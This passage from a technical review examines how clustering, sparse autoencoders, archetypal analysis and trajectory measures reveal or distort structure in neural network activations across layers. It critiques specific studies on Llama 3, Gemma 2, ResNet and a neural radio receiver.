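| Llama 3 8B | About 0.25 | 0.82 | Below 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3 70B | About 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.35 to 0.40 | 0.45 |
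| Mistral 7B | Below 0.18 | 0.63 | Below 0.05 | 0.2 |

(The appendix gives somewhat lower subject scores for some of these, such as 0.65 for Llama 3 70B.)

### Subjects and shared examples

With five examples in the prompt, over 80% of the questions in 75 of the 77 clusters at layer 4 of Llama 3 8B came from one subject. A hierarchical tree of the clusters placed medicine near biology and physics near chemistry. Doimo and colleagues conclude that a longer, relevant prompt helps the model identify the subject earlier and more accurately.

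Much of this might reflect text shared between prompts more than any understanding of the subjects. The examples came from a set with only five per subject. If each question received examples from its own subject, every five-example prompt about astronomy, for instance, contained the same five solved questions, possibly in a different order. Most of the text would then be identical within a subject and different between subjects. Clusters that match the subjects appeared as early as layer 3 or 4, which fits this simpler explanation.

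The study reports no control for the effect of shared examples. One option would be to draw a different five examples for each question from a larger pool on the same subject. Another would be to attach astronomy examples to law questions and see whether the clusters follow the examples or the question. Shared examples cannot be the only source of the subject structure, since the two Llama 3 models scored about 0.25 without any examples.

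### Answers after fine-tuning

In the second half of the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, four or five large clusters held over 70% of the questions, and over 90% of the questions within a cluster had the same letter. The adjusted Rand index was only 0.25 despite this uniformity, probably because it compares the clusters with the correct answers, and the model often chose wrong ones.

Suppose a model's clusters matched its own answers exactly, a share q of those answers were correct, the four letters were equally common and the errors were spread evenly. The index would then be

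ARI = ((4q − 1) / 3)²

The fine-tuned Llama 3 8B answered about 65% of the questions correctly, for which the formula gives 0.28. The formula gives 0.51 for Llama 3 70B and 0.24 for Mistral, compared with measured values of 0.45 and 0.2. The clusters therefore seem to match the models' own answers nearly as well as they could.

Few-shot prompting gave Llama 3 8B almost the same accuracy as fine-tuning (65.1% and 64.8%) without any such clusters. With five examples in the prompt, a single cluster held 70% of the questions in the last layers. The activations in these layers must still have encoded the model's answer, because the output depends on them, but no sparse region separated the four answers. Doimo and colleagues explain that an activation can be close to the boundary between answers as long as it is on the correct side. The probes similarly found information in ResNet152's activations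 that did not appear as clusters.

In Llama 3 70B, the larger and more accurate model, few-shot prompting also produced large clusters for the answers, with about 80% of the questions in five peaks. The two methods may therefore differ less in models that are more certain of their answers.

To find which layers fine-tuning changes most, the researchers measured the neighbourhood overlap between each fine-tuned model and its original. The overlap fell from about 0.5 to 0.3 between layers 13 and 17 in Llama 3 8B and Mistral, and from 0.6 to 0.4 after layer 33 in Llama 3 70B. The later layers changed most, as in the fine-tuned BERT models, but an overlap of 0.5 means that half the neighbours already differed before the drop.

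### Word classes in newer models

Later work has moved from whole prompts to single words. *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues, 2026) follows the words in 539 documents through two models that process text in both directions, ModernBERT and BigBird, and two that process it only from left to right, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. It measures intrinsic dimension and information imbalance rather than looking for density peaks. Information imbalance is related to neighbourhood overlap and is based on how highly a word's closest neighbours at one layer rank among its neighbours at another. A low value means that they are still close to the word.

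The dimension of function words, such as "the" and "of", tended to rise and fall earlier than that of nouns, verbs and other content words. Function words kept more of their original neighbours than content words did in the two-way models, but fewer in the middle layers of the left-to-right models. Vallisa and colleagues attribute this difference to word order. In "the old house", for example, a two-way model can connect "the" with "house" from the start, while a left-to-right model cannot use "house" when it processes "the".

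A transition layer calculated over all words is therefore an average of several different profiles. If the word list had more nouns, the shift from meaning to grammar that Smigaj claims for GPT-2 could appear at a different depth.

Vallisa and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell function words from content words using only these geometric measurements from all four models. It was right 87.8% of the time, against 59.3% when they shuffled each word's measurements. They take this as evidence that the geometry encodes grammatical role independently of the word itself. But word frequency could explain part of this accuracy. A document of 1,000 words contains "the" dozens of times, and those copies start out almost identical, so a word with many very close neighbours at the first layers is probably a function word. A test that matched function and content words by frequency would separate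 the two explanations.

*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* (2025) stays closer to the original method. It applies density-peak clustering to text embeddings and uses the adjusted Rand index to check whether the clusters recover the ten datasets that the texts came from.

### What replaces the choice of K

Density-peak clustering avoids the forced splits and mergers that come with a fixed K, and its clusters can have any shape. But the analyst still chooses how strict the noise test is and how to estimate the density. Doimo and colleagues varied the strictness Z for Llama 3 8B, at one early layer in each condition. Each cell gives the number of clusters and their adjusted Rand index with the subjects:

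| Condition | Z = 0 (no test) | Z = 1.6 | Z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 70 (0.28) | 34 (0.15) | 13 (0.02) |
| Five examples | 110 (0.72) | 77 (0.82) | 57 (0.81) |
| Fine-tuned | 69 (0.35) | 34 (0.23) | 17 (0.05) |

The subject clusters in the five-example condition hardly depend on Z. The weaker subject clusters in the other two conditions almost disappear under a strict test, so any claim about them should include results for several values of Z, as a k-means analysis should for K.

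The density estimate can matter even more. For the raw ImageNet pixels, Doimo found four peaks with k fixed at 30 but 49 with a method that picks a suitable k for each image. With the second method, a ResNet152 with random weights had roughly 50 to 100 peaks at every layer examined. The number of peaks alone therefore doesn't show that a network has learned anything, and the evidence in the ImageNet study comes from what the peaks contain.

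High intrinsic dimension is a harder problem. The density formula raises distance to the power d, so the difference in log density between two inputs is d times the difference in the logs of their distances. Overestimating d by a fifth enlarges every such difference by a fifth and lets more peaks pass the test. Doimo and colleagues cite earlier work that found density estimates reliable up to about 15 to 20 dimensions, depending on the data.

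The intrinsic dimension of the activations in their language models stayed between 4 and 22, but it was highest in the middle layers, where the density landscape changes, so the method is least reliable near the transition it is meant to locate. Other models and questions probably have the same problem. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peak dimensions of about 19 to 22 in six language models, even though their layers ranged from 768 to 2,048 numbers wide.

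In ResNet152 the dimension was highest at layer 34, the layer with a single density peak. Doimo notes that fewer peaks pass the noise test when the dimension is high, so that layer may contain groups the method could not detect. In the same layer, one image was among the 30 nearest neighbours of 75,663 others. A point like this, which is close to almost everything, is called a hub. The most common hubs were plain pictures of dots or blobs on an even background. When a few hubs appear in many neighbour lists, neighbourhood overlap between nearby layers can stay high even if the other neighbours change.

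The transition after layer 142 is better supported because it appears in both the neighbour lists and the density peaks, and the overlap results held for a wide range of k and for smaller samples of images. Neighbourhood overlap can be computed without estimating density or dimension. It can also be reported for each image separately, which would identify the images whose neighbours changed at a given step, but not the group they joined.

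## When one activation carries several concepts

Nearly all the methods described so far assign an activation to at most one cluster at each layer. But a single activation can encode a text's language, its topic and the part of speech of its last word, and one cluster label cannot represent all three. The attribute that the label represents may change from layer to layer even if the network still encodes all three.

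### Two attributes, one label

Suppose a model encodes a text's language along one axis and its topic along another. Between two layers it doubles the strength of the topic and leaves the language alone:

| Text | Earlier layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| English, football | (3, 2) | (3, 4) |
| English, cooking | (3, −2) | (3, −4) |
| French, football | (−3, 2) | (−3, 4) |
| French, cooking | (−3, −2) | (−3, −4) |

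As with the twelve words at the corners of a rectangle, k-means with K = 2 separates the texts only along the longer side. At the earlier layer, dividing by language leaves a sum of squares of 16 and dividing by topic leaves 36, so the clusters are the two languages. At the later layer, dividing by language leaves 64 and dividing by topic still leaves 36, so the clusters are the two topics, even though this layer encodes every text's language exactly as the earlier one did.

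Cluster paths can also fail to show a real change. If the topic coordinate is 0 for every text at one layer and ±2 at the next, the network has computed each text's topic between those layers. But the language clusters stay the same, so the cluster paths do too.

Setting K to 4 fixes this example too, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional yes-or-no attribute. Ten attributes give 1,024 combinations, about as many as the clusters Dalvi and colleagues used for BERT, and twenty give over a million. A sum of directions needs only one direction per attribute. Sparse autoencoders use such a sum, rewriting an activation x as

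x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

where b is a fixed vector, each d is the direction of one feature, and each z is that feature's strength for this input. Training keeps most of the strengths at zero. K-means is the extreme case in which b is zero, the directions are the centroids, and exactly one strength is 1 while the rest are 0.

### Clustering the parts of an image

Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, keep k-means but apply it to regions of images, so one photograph can belong to several clusters at the same layer. They work with one class at a time, for example 50 photographs of tow trucks:

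1. At the highest chosen layer, divide each image into regions whose positions have similar activations.
2. Move down a layer and divide each region further, using that layer's activations. Repeat down to the lowest chosen layer.
3. Cut out each region, enlarge it to full size and run it through the network with everything around it blacked out. Average its activations over all positions.
4. At each layer, sort the regions from all 50 images into 25 clusters and discard those with too few images. The remaining clusters are the layer's concepts.

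In VGG16, a cluster of wheels and a cluster of asphalt at one layer both contributed to a cluster of wheels on the road at the next. A cluster path cannot represent this because it gives the whole image one label per layer. Labelling each region separately avoids this, but the same problem arises when a region has both a notable colour and a notable texture, because each region still has only one label.

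To weight the link from a lower concept to a higher one, Kowal and colleagues first train a linear classifier to separate the lower concept's regions from random images. This gives a direction in the lower layer's activation space that points towards the concept. For each region of the higher concept, they then calculate whether a small step in that direction would bring the region's later activation closer to the higher concept's centroid:

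weight = regions that would move closer / all regions of the higher concept

If 30 of 40 regions would move closer, the weight is 0.75. A direction with no consistent effect would score about 0.5. The printed formula seems to have the wrong sign, since it counts regions whose distance would grow, but the explanation beside it is clear. According to its supplement, *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* compares each weight with 20 scores from random images and keeps only links whose weights differ significantly from those scores.

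The supplement also gives averages for ResNet50, a convolutional classifier. The region sizes come from a separate table for the same network.

| Stage of ResNet50 | Average region, share of image | Concepts per class | Average link weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2% | 10.4 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 8.0 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 23.9% | 5.1 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 47.9% | 3.0 | 0.92 |

Kowal and colleagues analysed every layer of several networks and found that the number of concepts peaked at around 20 about a third of the way through, then fell to about two at the end, which were usually the object and its background. They explain that early layers hold many simple features that classes share, while late layers hold a few specific ones.

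The procedure itself probably causes part of this fall. Because it only subdivides regions as it moves down the layers, lower layers cannot have fewer regions than higher ones. An image has room for only about two regions that each cover 48% of it. Running the same steps on a network with random weights would show how much of the fall comes from training.

The weights are also easy to misread. The first stage's average of 0.41 is below the neutral value of 0.5, which suggests that many links there oppose the higher concept rather than weakly support it. The weights don't measure the size of an effect, because each region counts equally, however far it would move.

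Convolutional networks and transformers differed most near the output, where the transformers' link weights varied more. For the tow truck class, over half the concepts in ResNet50's late layers showed mainly background, compared with only one in MViT, a transformer.

The links come from the network's gradients, so they are more than correlations between cluster labels. But a gradient predicts the effect of a very small change, and Kowal and colleagues did not move a region's activation towards a lower concept to see whether it joined the higher one. They checked the links only by correlation, finding that concepts with stronger paths to the output also had higher total scores for the class. That total sums the scores of a concept's regions, so it also depends on how many regions the concept has.

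They intervened on the concepts by subtracting, for 50 classes, the direction of a randomly chosen concept at each of four layers. Accuracy fell faster than when they subtracted random directions. In MobileNetV3, the average accuracy over all strengths of subtraction was 0.24 for concepts and 0.32 for random directions. However, a centroid also contains whatever component all activations share, and removing that could harm any prediction. Subtracting the concepts of unrelated classes would have been a stricter control.

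The maps can suggest where a mistake began. When ResNet50 misclassified a tricycle as a rickshaw, the wheels and handlebars were closest to tricycle concepts, but the background and a folding hood were closest to rickshaw concepts from the second stage onwards. Kowal and colleagues say only that this may have caused the error. Painting out the hood and classifying the image again would help test whether it did.

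### Graded membership

Vielhaben and colleagues give each activation a score for every cluster instead of a single label. They took one patch from each image in a quarter of ImageNet's training set and recorded its activations in four vision transformers. They then compressed each activation's 768 numbers with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points close together, and clustered the compressed activations with HDBSCAN. An activation's score for a cluster depends on its distance from the cluster's densest points and on how much of an outlier it is.

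Graded scores give almost identical results for two almost identical activations on either side of a cluster border. They still don't solve the problem of representing several concepts at once, because an activation's scores can add up to at most 1. Vielhaben and colleagues interpret each score as the probability that the activation belongs to the cluster. If there were one cluster for English and another for football, an English text about football could score 0.5 for each, the same as a text halfway between the two clusters. A sparse autoencoder has no such limit, so its features for English and football can both be fully active.

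The paper compares its method with k-means by counting how often a layer's most similar layer is one of its neighbours. For patches, k-means did equally well on two of the four transformers and scored one layer lower on the other two. For the token that summarises the whole image, it scored one to four layers lower out of twelve. The test measures how smoothly clusters change from layer to layer, so clusters that captured only the strongest attribute could also pass it.

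The four transformers had the same architecture but different training. Three learned without class labels, and their patches regrouped mainly around layers 6 and 7, where clusters began to depend more on image content and less on patch position. The fourth learned from class labels and changed abruptly between layers 9 and 10. Vielhaben and colleagues compare this change with the nucleation that Doimo and colleagues found in ResNet152.

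The abrupt change is the less certain result, because from layer 8 of that transformer onwards, UMAP distorted the distances much more and repeated runs agreed less with each other. Vielhaben and colleagues say the clustering is less trustworthy in those layers.

### Matching features between layers

Since all the layers of a transformer share the residual stream, an analyst can compare a feature's direction at one layer with the directions at the next. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) did this for Gemma 2, a language model from Google. Each layer had its own sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features. In layers 5 to 24, an average of 68 to 83 features per layer were active on a token, so each token belonged to dozens of groups at once.

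Features, like clusters, are numbered arbitrarily, so Balagansky and colleagues looked for the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total squared difference between the paired features' weights. This is the same kind of task as Hungarian matching. The method compares directions instead of members, so it needs no input data and is closer to centroid similarity than to membership overlap.

Differences in scale between layers complicate the comparison. These autoencoders switch a feature on only when its value exceeds a learned threshold, θ, and the thresholds rise with depth as the vectors in the residual stream get longer. Balagansky and colleagues multiply each feature's direction by θ and divide the weights that detect it by θ. This leaves the autoencoder's output unchanged but makes the length of each direction reflect the scale of its layer. The step, called folding, improved the matches.

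A language model then compared written descriptions of the paired features. It rated almost none of the early-layer pairs as having the same meaning, and the share of pairs with the same meaning began to rise only after layer 10. After that, a feature's matches stayed similar to it for about five layers.

The poor early matches may come partly from the autoencoders. The average number of active features fell from 141 at layer 2 to 59 at layer 3, then rose to 125 at layer 4. Using autoencoders with more similar averages across layers improved the results. Unequal cluster counts distort comparisons in a similar way. But uneven feature counts can't be the whole explanation, since the averages were already similar from layer 5 onward.

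Balagansky and colleagues also used the matches to skip a layer:

1. Break the activation at layer t into features.
2. Replace each feature with its match at layer t + 1, keeping its strength.
3. Add up the matched features and use the result as the output of layer t + 1.

From layer 10 onwards, skipping a layer this way made the model's predictions only slightly worse on ordinary web text. This test intervenes on the model, but it gives little evidence about whether the matches are right. For comparison, the researchers also skipped the layer and rebuilt the previous activation from its own features, without any matching. The matched version did at best about as well as this in the later layers, and worse in the early ones. The result therefore mainly shows that Gemma 2 can skip one of its later layers with little loss, which is plausible when each layer adds only a little to the residual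 stream.

One-to-one matching between dictionaries of equal size gives every feature a partner, even if the match is poor. Between layers 19 and 20, features in the pairs with the smallest errors had similar meanings, while features in the pairs with the largest errors had no real counterpart. Balagansky and colleagues set no maximum error for a match, so they don't report the overall share of features without one. They acknowledge that some features do not match one to one.

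### Where a feature comes from

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, drop the one-to-one rule and trace each feature backwards. A transformer layer adds to the stream through attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. For a feature at the layer's output, the researchers find the most similar direction in the stream before the layer, in the attention output and in the MLP output.

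| Similar feature in the earlier stream | Similar feature in the attention or MLP output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Inherited |
| Yes | Yes | Inherited and modified |
| No | Yes | New at this layer |
| No | No | Unknown |

To check this on real text, they recorded which of the matched features were active on the same token in Gemma 2. Features of unknown or unclear origin were prominent up to about layer 5. The mix was fairly stable from layer 6 to layer 15. After that, more features were inherited, and from layer 18 the MLP introduced fewer new ones. These results show only correlation, since two features can be active together without one causing the other.

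Laptev and colleagues removed a feature's matched predecessor from one token's activation and checked whether the later feature switched off. At layers 6, 12 and 18, removing the closest match worked much better than removing one chosen at random from the five closest.

This intervention is less conclusive than it seems, because a layer adds its output to the stream. Removing a direction from the stream before the layer means it is also missing afterwards, unless the layer puts it back. If the later feature has nearly the same direction, it will usually switch off regardless of what the layer computes. Directions further down the list overlap less with the later feature, so removing them would have less effect for the same reason. The test confirms that the feature persists in the stream, but not that the network calculates one feature from the other.

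A second intervention measured the effect on the model's writing. The researchers chose features related to physics, traced them back through the layers, and weakened them while the model continued a sentence about theoretical physics. Weakening the traced features at several layers suppressed the topic better than weakening only the original set, and the text stayed coherent. The traced features evidently matter for the topic, but this method changes more features than the baseline does, so the comparison doesn't show that each link between the traced features is correct. A fairer baseline would add the same number of physics features, chosen without tracing, to the original set.

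Matches between layers also need to be compared with matches within a single layer. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) matched features between autoencoders that differed only in their random seed and tested whether the effect of removing a feature carried over to its match. Of 512 matched pairs, 54, 230 and 356 passed in three different settings, while none of 4,608 deliberately mismatched pairs passed. At one layer of the image model DINOv2, 208 of 512 strong matches failed. Similar directions can therefore have different effects even within one layer, so a failed match between two layers is weak evidence that the network has changed anything.

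### The case for k-means

If assigning each activation to only one cluster were a serious limitation, k-means should approximate activations much less accurately than a sparse autoencoder. The usual measure of accuracy is variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the approximation's squared error to the total variance.

An informal experiment on Pythia-70M, a small language model, replaced each activation with the nearest of several thousand k-means centroids. The centroids explained 72% to 87% of the variance, about as much as basic sparse autoencoders, but better autoencoders often exceeded 90%. In an informal replication on GPT-2, 3,072 centroids explained about 87%, compared with 95% for an autoencoder that used 32 features per token.

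The researcher behind the Pythia experiment first reported up to 90%, then lowered the figure after readers found that he had calculated it differently from the autoencoders' figure. He considers the corrected result evidence neither for nor against sparse autoencoders and warns that the ones in the comparison may have been weak. A quick test on random data, with code he had not checked, gave 70% to 85%. If that holds up, the high score comes more from using thousands of centroids than from groups in the activations.

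Clusters can also score high while missing an attribute entirely. In the example with the four texts, the language clusters explain 9/13 = 69% of the variance at the earlier layer, and the topic clusters explain 16/25 = 64% at the later layer, but neither set captures the other attribute.

A 2026 blog post makes a better case by looking at what the clusters contain. It divided activations from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into 64 clusters, then split every cluster in two, five times in a row, to get 2,048. Many of these were easy to interpret. For example, the word "in" had separate clusters for uses after a verb, in medical texts and at the start of a sentence.

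A language model could tell a real cluster's examples from a random mixture about 97% of the time, compared with 79% for a sparse autoencoder's features. The post acknowledges that this comparison is biased towards the clusters. Each of the 64 clusters had about 161,000 candidate examples, and the language model saw only the 20 most typical. An autoencoder feature had about 39 candidates, so the 20 shown included many weak examples.

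The clusters for "in" also illustrate the objection. A cluster for "in" in medical texts combines a word with a subject, so "of" in medical texts would need another cluster, and the labels would not show that the two share a subject. Nested clusters let an analyst name more combinations, but the analyst still cannot follow the medical attribute on its own from one layer to the next.

The post also describes replacing the last activation of a prompt ending in "import java" with one pointing towards the centroid of a cluster for "org". The model normally continued this prompt with Java's standard library, but after the replacement it continued with packages whose names begin with "org". So a centroid can direct what the model writes next, at least in the two examples shown. Because the replacement changed the whole activation, it does not show which of the centroid's attributes had the effect.

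To find more than one attribute with k-means, the analyst could cluster a layer's activations, subtract each activation's cluster centroid from it, and cluster what is left. For the four texts, the first round at the earlier layer finds language and the second finds topic. At the later layer the order is reversed, but both groupings have the same members, so comparing every round at one layer with every round at the other would show that the texts have not regrouped. Language and topic separate this cleanly only because they are independent and add together. If most of the French texts were about cooking, subtracting the language centroids would also remove part of the topic.

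## Whether the groups are in the network or imposed by the analyst

K-means returns K groups from any data. Given 10,000 points spread evenly along a line and K = 5, it returns five clusters of 2,000 points each. Rerunning it with new random seeds will not expose the problem, because equal segments have the lowest within-cluster sum of squares and the best run finds them every time. A clustering can therefore be stable even when the data contain no groups.

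An analyst who calls a group real may mean that the activations form dense regions separated by sparser ones, which the noise test in density-peak clustering checks. The analyst may also mean that the network processes inputs on either side of a border differently. One can be true without the other. Researchers who looked for separate clusters in a neural radio receiver found a continuum. Mixture-of-experts models divide their own activations into groups, whether or not there are gaps between them.

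### A radio receiver without clusters

*Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (Tuononen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) studies DeepRx, a convolutional network that recovers the transmitted bits from a radio signal. The researchers simulated 40,000 signals with signal-to-noise ratios (SNR) from −10 decibels, where the noise is ten times as strong as the signal, to 25 decibels, where the signal is about 300 times as strong as the noise.

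They began with Neural Activation Patterns, the HDBSCAN method that Bäuerle and colleagues had developed for image classifiers. It divides the summary of each neuron's grid by its largest absolute value in the dataset before clustering. Tuononen and colleagues changed four steps:

1. **Normalisation.** They shift and rescale each neuron's values to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. **Summary.** They estimate the whole distribution of values in a grid and record its height at ten points. A grid of zeros and a grid that is half −1 and half 1 have the same mean, but their distributions are different.
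3. **Distance.** They replace Euclidean distance with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares two distributions p and q with their average m:

D(p, q) = √( ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m) )

4. **Selection.** Besides the leaves of HDBSCAN's cluster tree, the fine groups that Bäuerle and colleagues used, they tried "excess of mass", which prefers the groups that persist over the widest range of densities.

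With the leaves and a minimum cluster size of five, the original method left 59% to 97% of the signals unclustered, and the share grew with more data. The new summary and distance did not solve this. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, the original method left 73% to 95% of the pictures unclustered, but the sample had only about 13 pictures for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which makes dense groups hard to form. Still, Bäuerle and colleagues did not report how many images their clusters left out, so the groups that practitioners found easy to name may cover only a small part of the data.

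Excess of mass placed far more signals in clusters, but nearly all of them landed in the same one. These are the results for one layer, again with a minimum size of five:

| | Original method | Refined method |
|---|---|---|
| Signals in the largest cluster | 38,373 | 33,063 |
| Other clusters | Two, with 7 and 6 signals | Seven, with 5 to 14 signals each |
| Unclustered signals | 1,614 | 6,885 |
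| DBCV | 0.06 | 0.01 |

DBCV is a score for density-based clusterings that runs from −1 to 1 and rises when clusters are dense and well separated. Both values are close to 0. The largest cluster under the original method is also hardly a group, because it contains all but a few of the dataset's signals. Its SNR has a mean of 7.5 decibels and a standard deviation of 10.1, exactly the values for signals spread evenly between −10 and 25 decibels.

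The result also depended heavily on the settings. Under the original method, raising the minimum cluster size from 11 to 13 increased the number of unclustered signals from 8,935 to 37,495 and the number of clusters from two to six. An analyst who tried only one of these settings would not have seen how much the result depended on that choice.

A two-dimensional plot of the same activations showed a continuous path ordered by SNR. With the refined summary, the plot showed two paths that met at low SNR. HDBSCAN treats a fork as one cluster if its branches are connected, so a single cluster does not mean the activations have no structure. The continuous path also makes physical sense, because conventional receivers adjust gradually as noise increases, without switching methods at any threshold.

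Tuononen and colleagues made the plot with UMAP, which can distort data. When they used UMAP to compress the output layer's activations to five dimensions before clustering, they obtained 1,176 clusters with no clear physical meaning. Without it they obtained 139, which lay towards the low and high ends of the SNR range. They suspect that UMAP split a continuous shape into pieces. Vielhaben and colleagues also clustered activations after compressing them with UMAP, which may have created some of their patch groups in the same way. But because this distortion splits continuous shapes, an unbroken path in a UMAP plot is less likely to be an artifact than a set of separate islands.

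The continuum comes partly from the inputs, because the simulation drew SNR values evenly from the whole range. If it had used only −10 and 25 decibels, the same network would probably have produced two well-separated clusters. Clusters therefore depend on both the network and the dataset, and a gap between two groups may exist only because the dataset lacks inputs that would fall between them.

Tuononen and colleagues also checked whether unfamiliar signals fell outside the clusters. These signals had echoes spread over 1,000 nanoseconds, compared with at most 300 in training. The original method assigned 15.6% of them to a cluster, while the refined method assigned only two signals. The refined method also rejected more familiar signals, assigning 79.0% to a cluster compared with 91.8% for the original. The researchers take this as indirect support for the quality of the clustering. But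 when one cluster holds almost everything, the test measures only how well the method draws a border around the training data, not how well it divides the data inside. The researchers also tried only one kind of unfamiliar signal.

### How cutting a continuum creates moves

Suppose ten signals, numbered in order of SNR, lie on a line at two layers of a network:

| Signal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
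|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position at layer 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Position at layer 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |

The second layer spreads out the three strongest signals and leaves the others where they were. With K = 2, the best division at layer 1 separates signals 1 to 5 from signals 6 to 10, while at layer 2 it separates signals 1 to 7 from signals 8 to 10. Signals 6 and 7 appear to have changed groups, and the adjusted Rand index between the layers is only 0.29.

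Yet the activations of signals 6 and 7 did not change between the two layers. The three signals whose activations did change stayed in their cluster, but they shifted its centroid from 8 to 11, which moved the border between the clusters in the same direction. The order of the signals stayed the same.

These false moves become more common as the number of clusters, K, rises. Ten clusters on a line have nine borders. If each border shifts past a different 1% of the inputs, 9% of the inputs change clusters without any regrouping.

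A continuum can also imitate another supposed sign of structure, which is that inputs follow only a few of the possible paths. If the inputs keep the same order on a line, each layer's K clusters make K − 1 cuts in that order. Over L layers, the cuts divide the inputs into at most

L × (K − 1) + 1

stretches, and all the inputs in a stretch share a path. With five clusters at each of four layers, that gives 17 paths out of a possible 625. Kroeger and Bindschaedler found 131 in their hair-colour network, so their faces cannot lie on a single line of this kind. A continuum with several dimensions would allow more paths, however, so a low share of occupied paths is not enough to show that the groups are discrete.

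The analyst can check for boundary effects by calculating each input's margin, which is how much closer it is to its own centroid than to the next nearest one. At layer 1, signal 6 is 2 units from its own centroid and 3 from the other, so its margin is 1, while signal 10 has a margin of 5. If nearly all the inputs that change clusters have small margins, the most likely explanation is that the border between clusters shifted. A real reorganisation should also move inputs from the middle of a cluster and replace many of their nearest neighbours.

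### Describing activations by their extremes

Archetypal analysis avoids borders by describing each activation as a mixture of extreme cases, called archetypes:

x ≈ a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … + a_K z_K

Each z is an archetype, and the weights a are never negative and add up to 1. The archetypes are mixtures of real activations, so they cannot lie outside the data. Unlike centroids, which lie in the middle of their groups, archetypes lie at the edges of the whole dataset.

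For the ten signals, two archetypes would lie at the ends of the line. Signal 6 is 56% of the way to the high-SNR end at layer 1 and 42% at layer 2. Signal 5 goes from 44% to 33%, and signal 7 from 67% to 50%. The change is gradual, and no signal switches to another group while its neighbour remains in the old one.

In *Explaining Latent Representations of Neural Networks with Archetypal Analysis*, Wedenborg, Dorszewski and colleagues (2026) applied the method layer by layer to convolutional networks and vision transformers. They report that the archetypes were robust and did not depend on the dataset, and that mixtures of archetypes could explain individual decisions. Robustness matters because archetypes lie at the edges of the data, and unusual inputs affect those edges much more than they affect averages.

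The analyst still has to choose K, and archetypal analysis returns K extremes from any data. In a round cloud of points, which has no corners, the positions of these extremes are largely arbitrary. Because the weights add up to 1, the method also shares the main limitation of graded cluster membership. It works best on data like the receiver's, where a few extremes define a range and most inputs fall in between.

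### Measuring trajectories without clusters

Another option is to measure how activations move through the layers without grouping them. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* does this for 150 short prompts in GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-1.5B. For most measurements, it averages the activations over the words of a prompt, so each prompt has one point per layer and its trajectory is the line through those points.

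Thirty of the prompts are about animals, vehicles or emotions. For each layer, the researchers rescale the activations to length 1 and calculate a convergence index:

convergence = mean distance to prompts in other categories − mean distance within the category

If animal prompts are on average 0.6 from each other and 1.0 from the other prompts, the index is 0.4. The index was near zero in the early layers, started rising in the middle of each network, and peaked at 0.41 in GPT-2, 0.58 in TinyLlama and 0.53 in Qwen2.5. The peaks were 0.02 or 0.03 when the category labels were randomly shuffled.

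The shuffled labels make it unlikely that chance produced the result. But the index is the difference between two distances, so it can rise without any convergence. If the animal prompts stay 0.8 apart while their distance to the other prompts grows from 0.8 to 1.2, the index rises from 0 to 0.4. Plotting the two distances separately would show which one changed. The measure also requires a person to choose the categories in advance, so researchers can use it only to test groupings they have already proposed.

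The second main result concerns ambiguous words, such as "bank" in a sentence about a river and in one about savings. The researchers use "bifurcation" for the growing distance between the word's trajectories in the two sentences. In GPT-2, this distance reportedly grew from 0.11 at the start to 0.67 at the last layer, with the growth beginning about a fifth of the way through the network. The reported increases were 5.6 times for GPT-2, 4.9 for TinyLlama and 5.1 for Qwen2.5, compared with 1.1 for words with only one meaning.

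These numbers need checking. Dividing 0.67 by 0.11 gives 6.1, not 5.6, and the plot's caption gives an increase of 6.5 times "in mock data". The starting distance should also be exactly 0, which would make the ratio undefined, because TinyLlama and Qwen2.5 add no information about position to a word's initial embedding, so the same word starts with the same embedding in both sentences. The starting distance may come from averaging over the other words. If so, part of the separation reflects the rest of each sentence and not the ambiguous word. The code is public, so other researchers could settle this by rerunning it.

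According to the paper, all its effects vanish when the layers are shuffled and when the network has random weights. The shuffled-layer control is the weaker of the two because shuffling disrupts a steady rise in distance, such as 1, 2, 3, 4, whatever caused it. The control can show that depth matters, but not that the trend has anything to do with meaning.

Random weights are a better test because they keep the architecture and remove what training has added. The paper reports this control for two other measurements. Curvature, the average angle by which a trajectory turns from one layer to the next, was between 0.71 and 0.83 radians for reasoning prompts and between 0.27 and 0.31 for small variations in wording. In an untrained network, the two kinds of prompt differed by less than 0.05. Cosine similarity between neighbouring layers stayed above 0.92 in untrained networks, whereas trained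 networks had distinct phases of rapid and slow change. Training therefore affects how the activations move. The results on convergence and bifurcation would be more convincing with comparable figures from untrained networks.

### Groups that the model forms itself

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the MLP in a transformer layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, each layer has 32 experts and each token uses four. The tokens sent to the same expert form a group without an analyst having to choose it.

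The router gives expert e a score

s_e = r_e · h

where h is the token's activation and r_e is a list of weights learned in training. The experts with the highest scores process the token. K-means works in almost the same way. The centroid c nearest to h is the one with the highest value of

c · h − ½‖c‖²

since the remaining term in the squared distance, ‖h‖², is the same for every centroid. Both rules compare linear scores, and both draw flat borders. A router also assigns experts to every token, even if the activations form a continuum. The difference is that its borders have consequences, because tokens on opposite sides pass through different weights.

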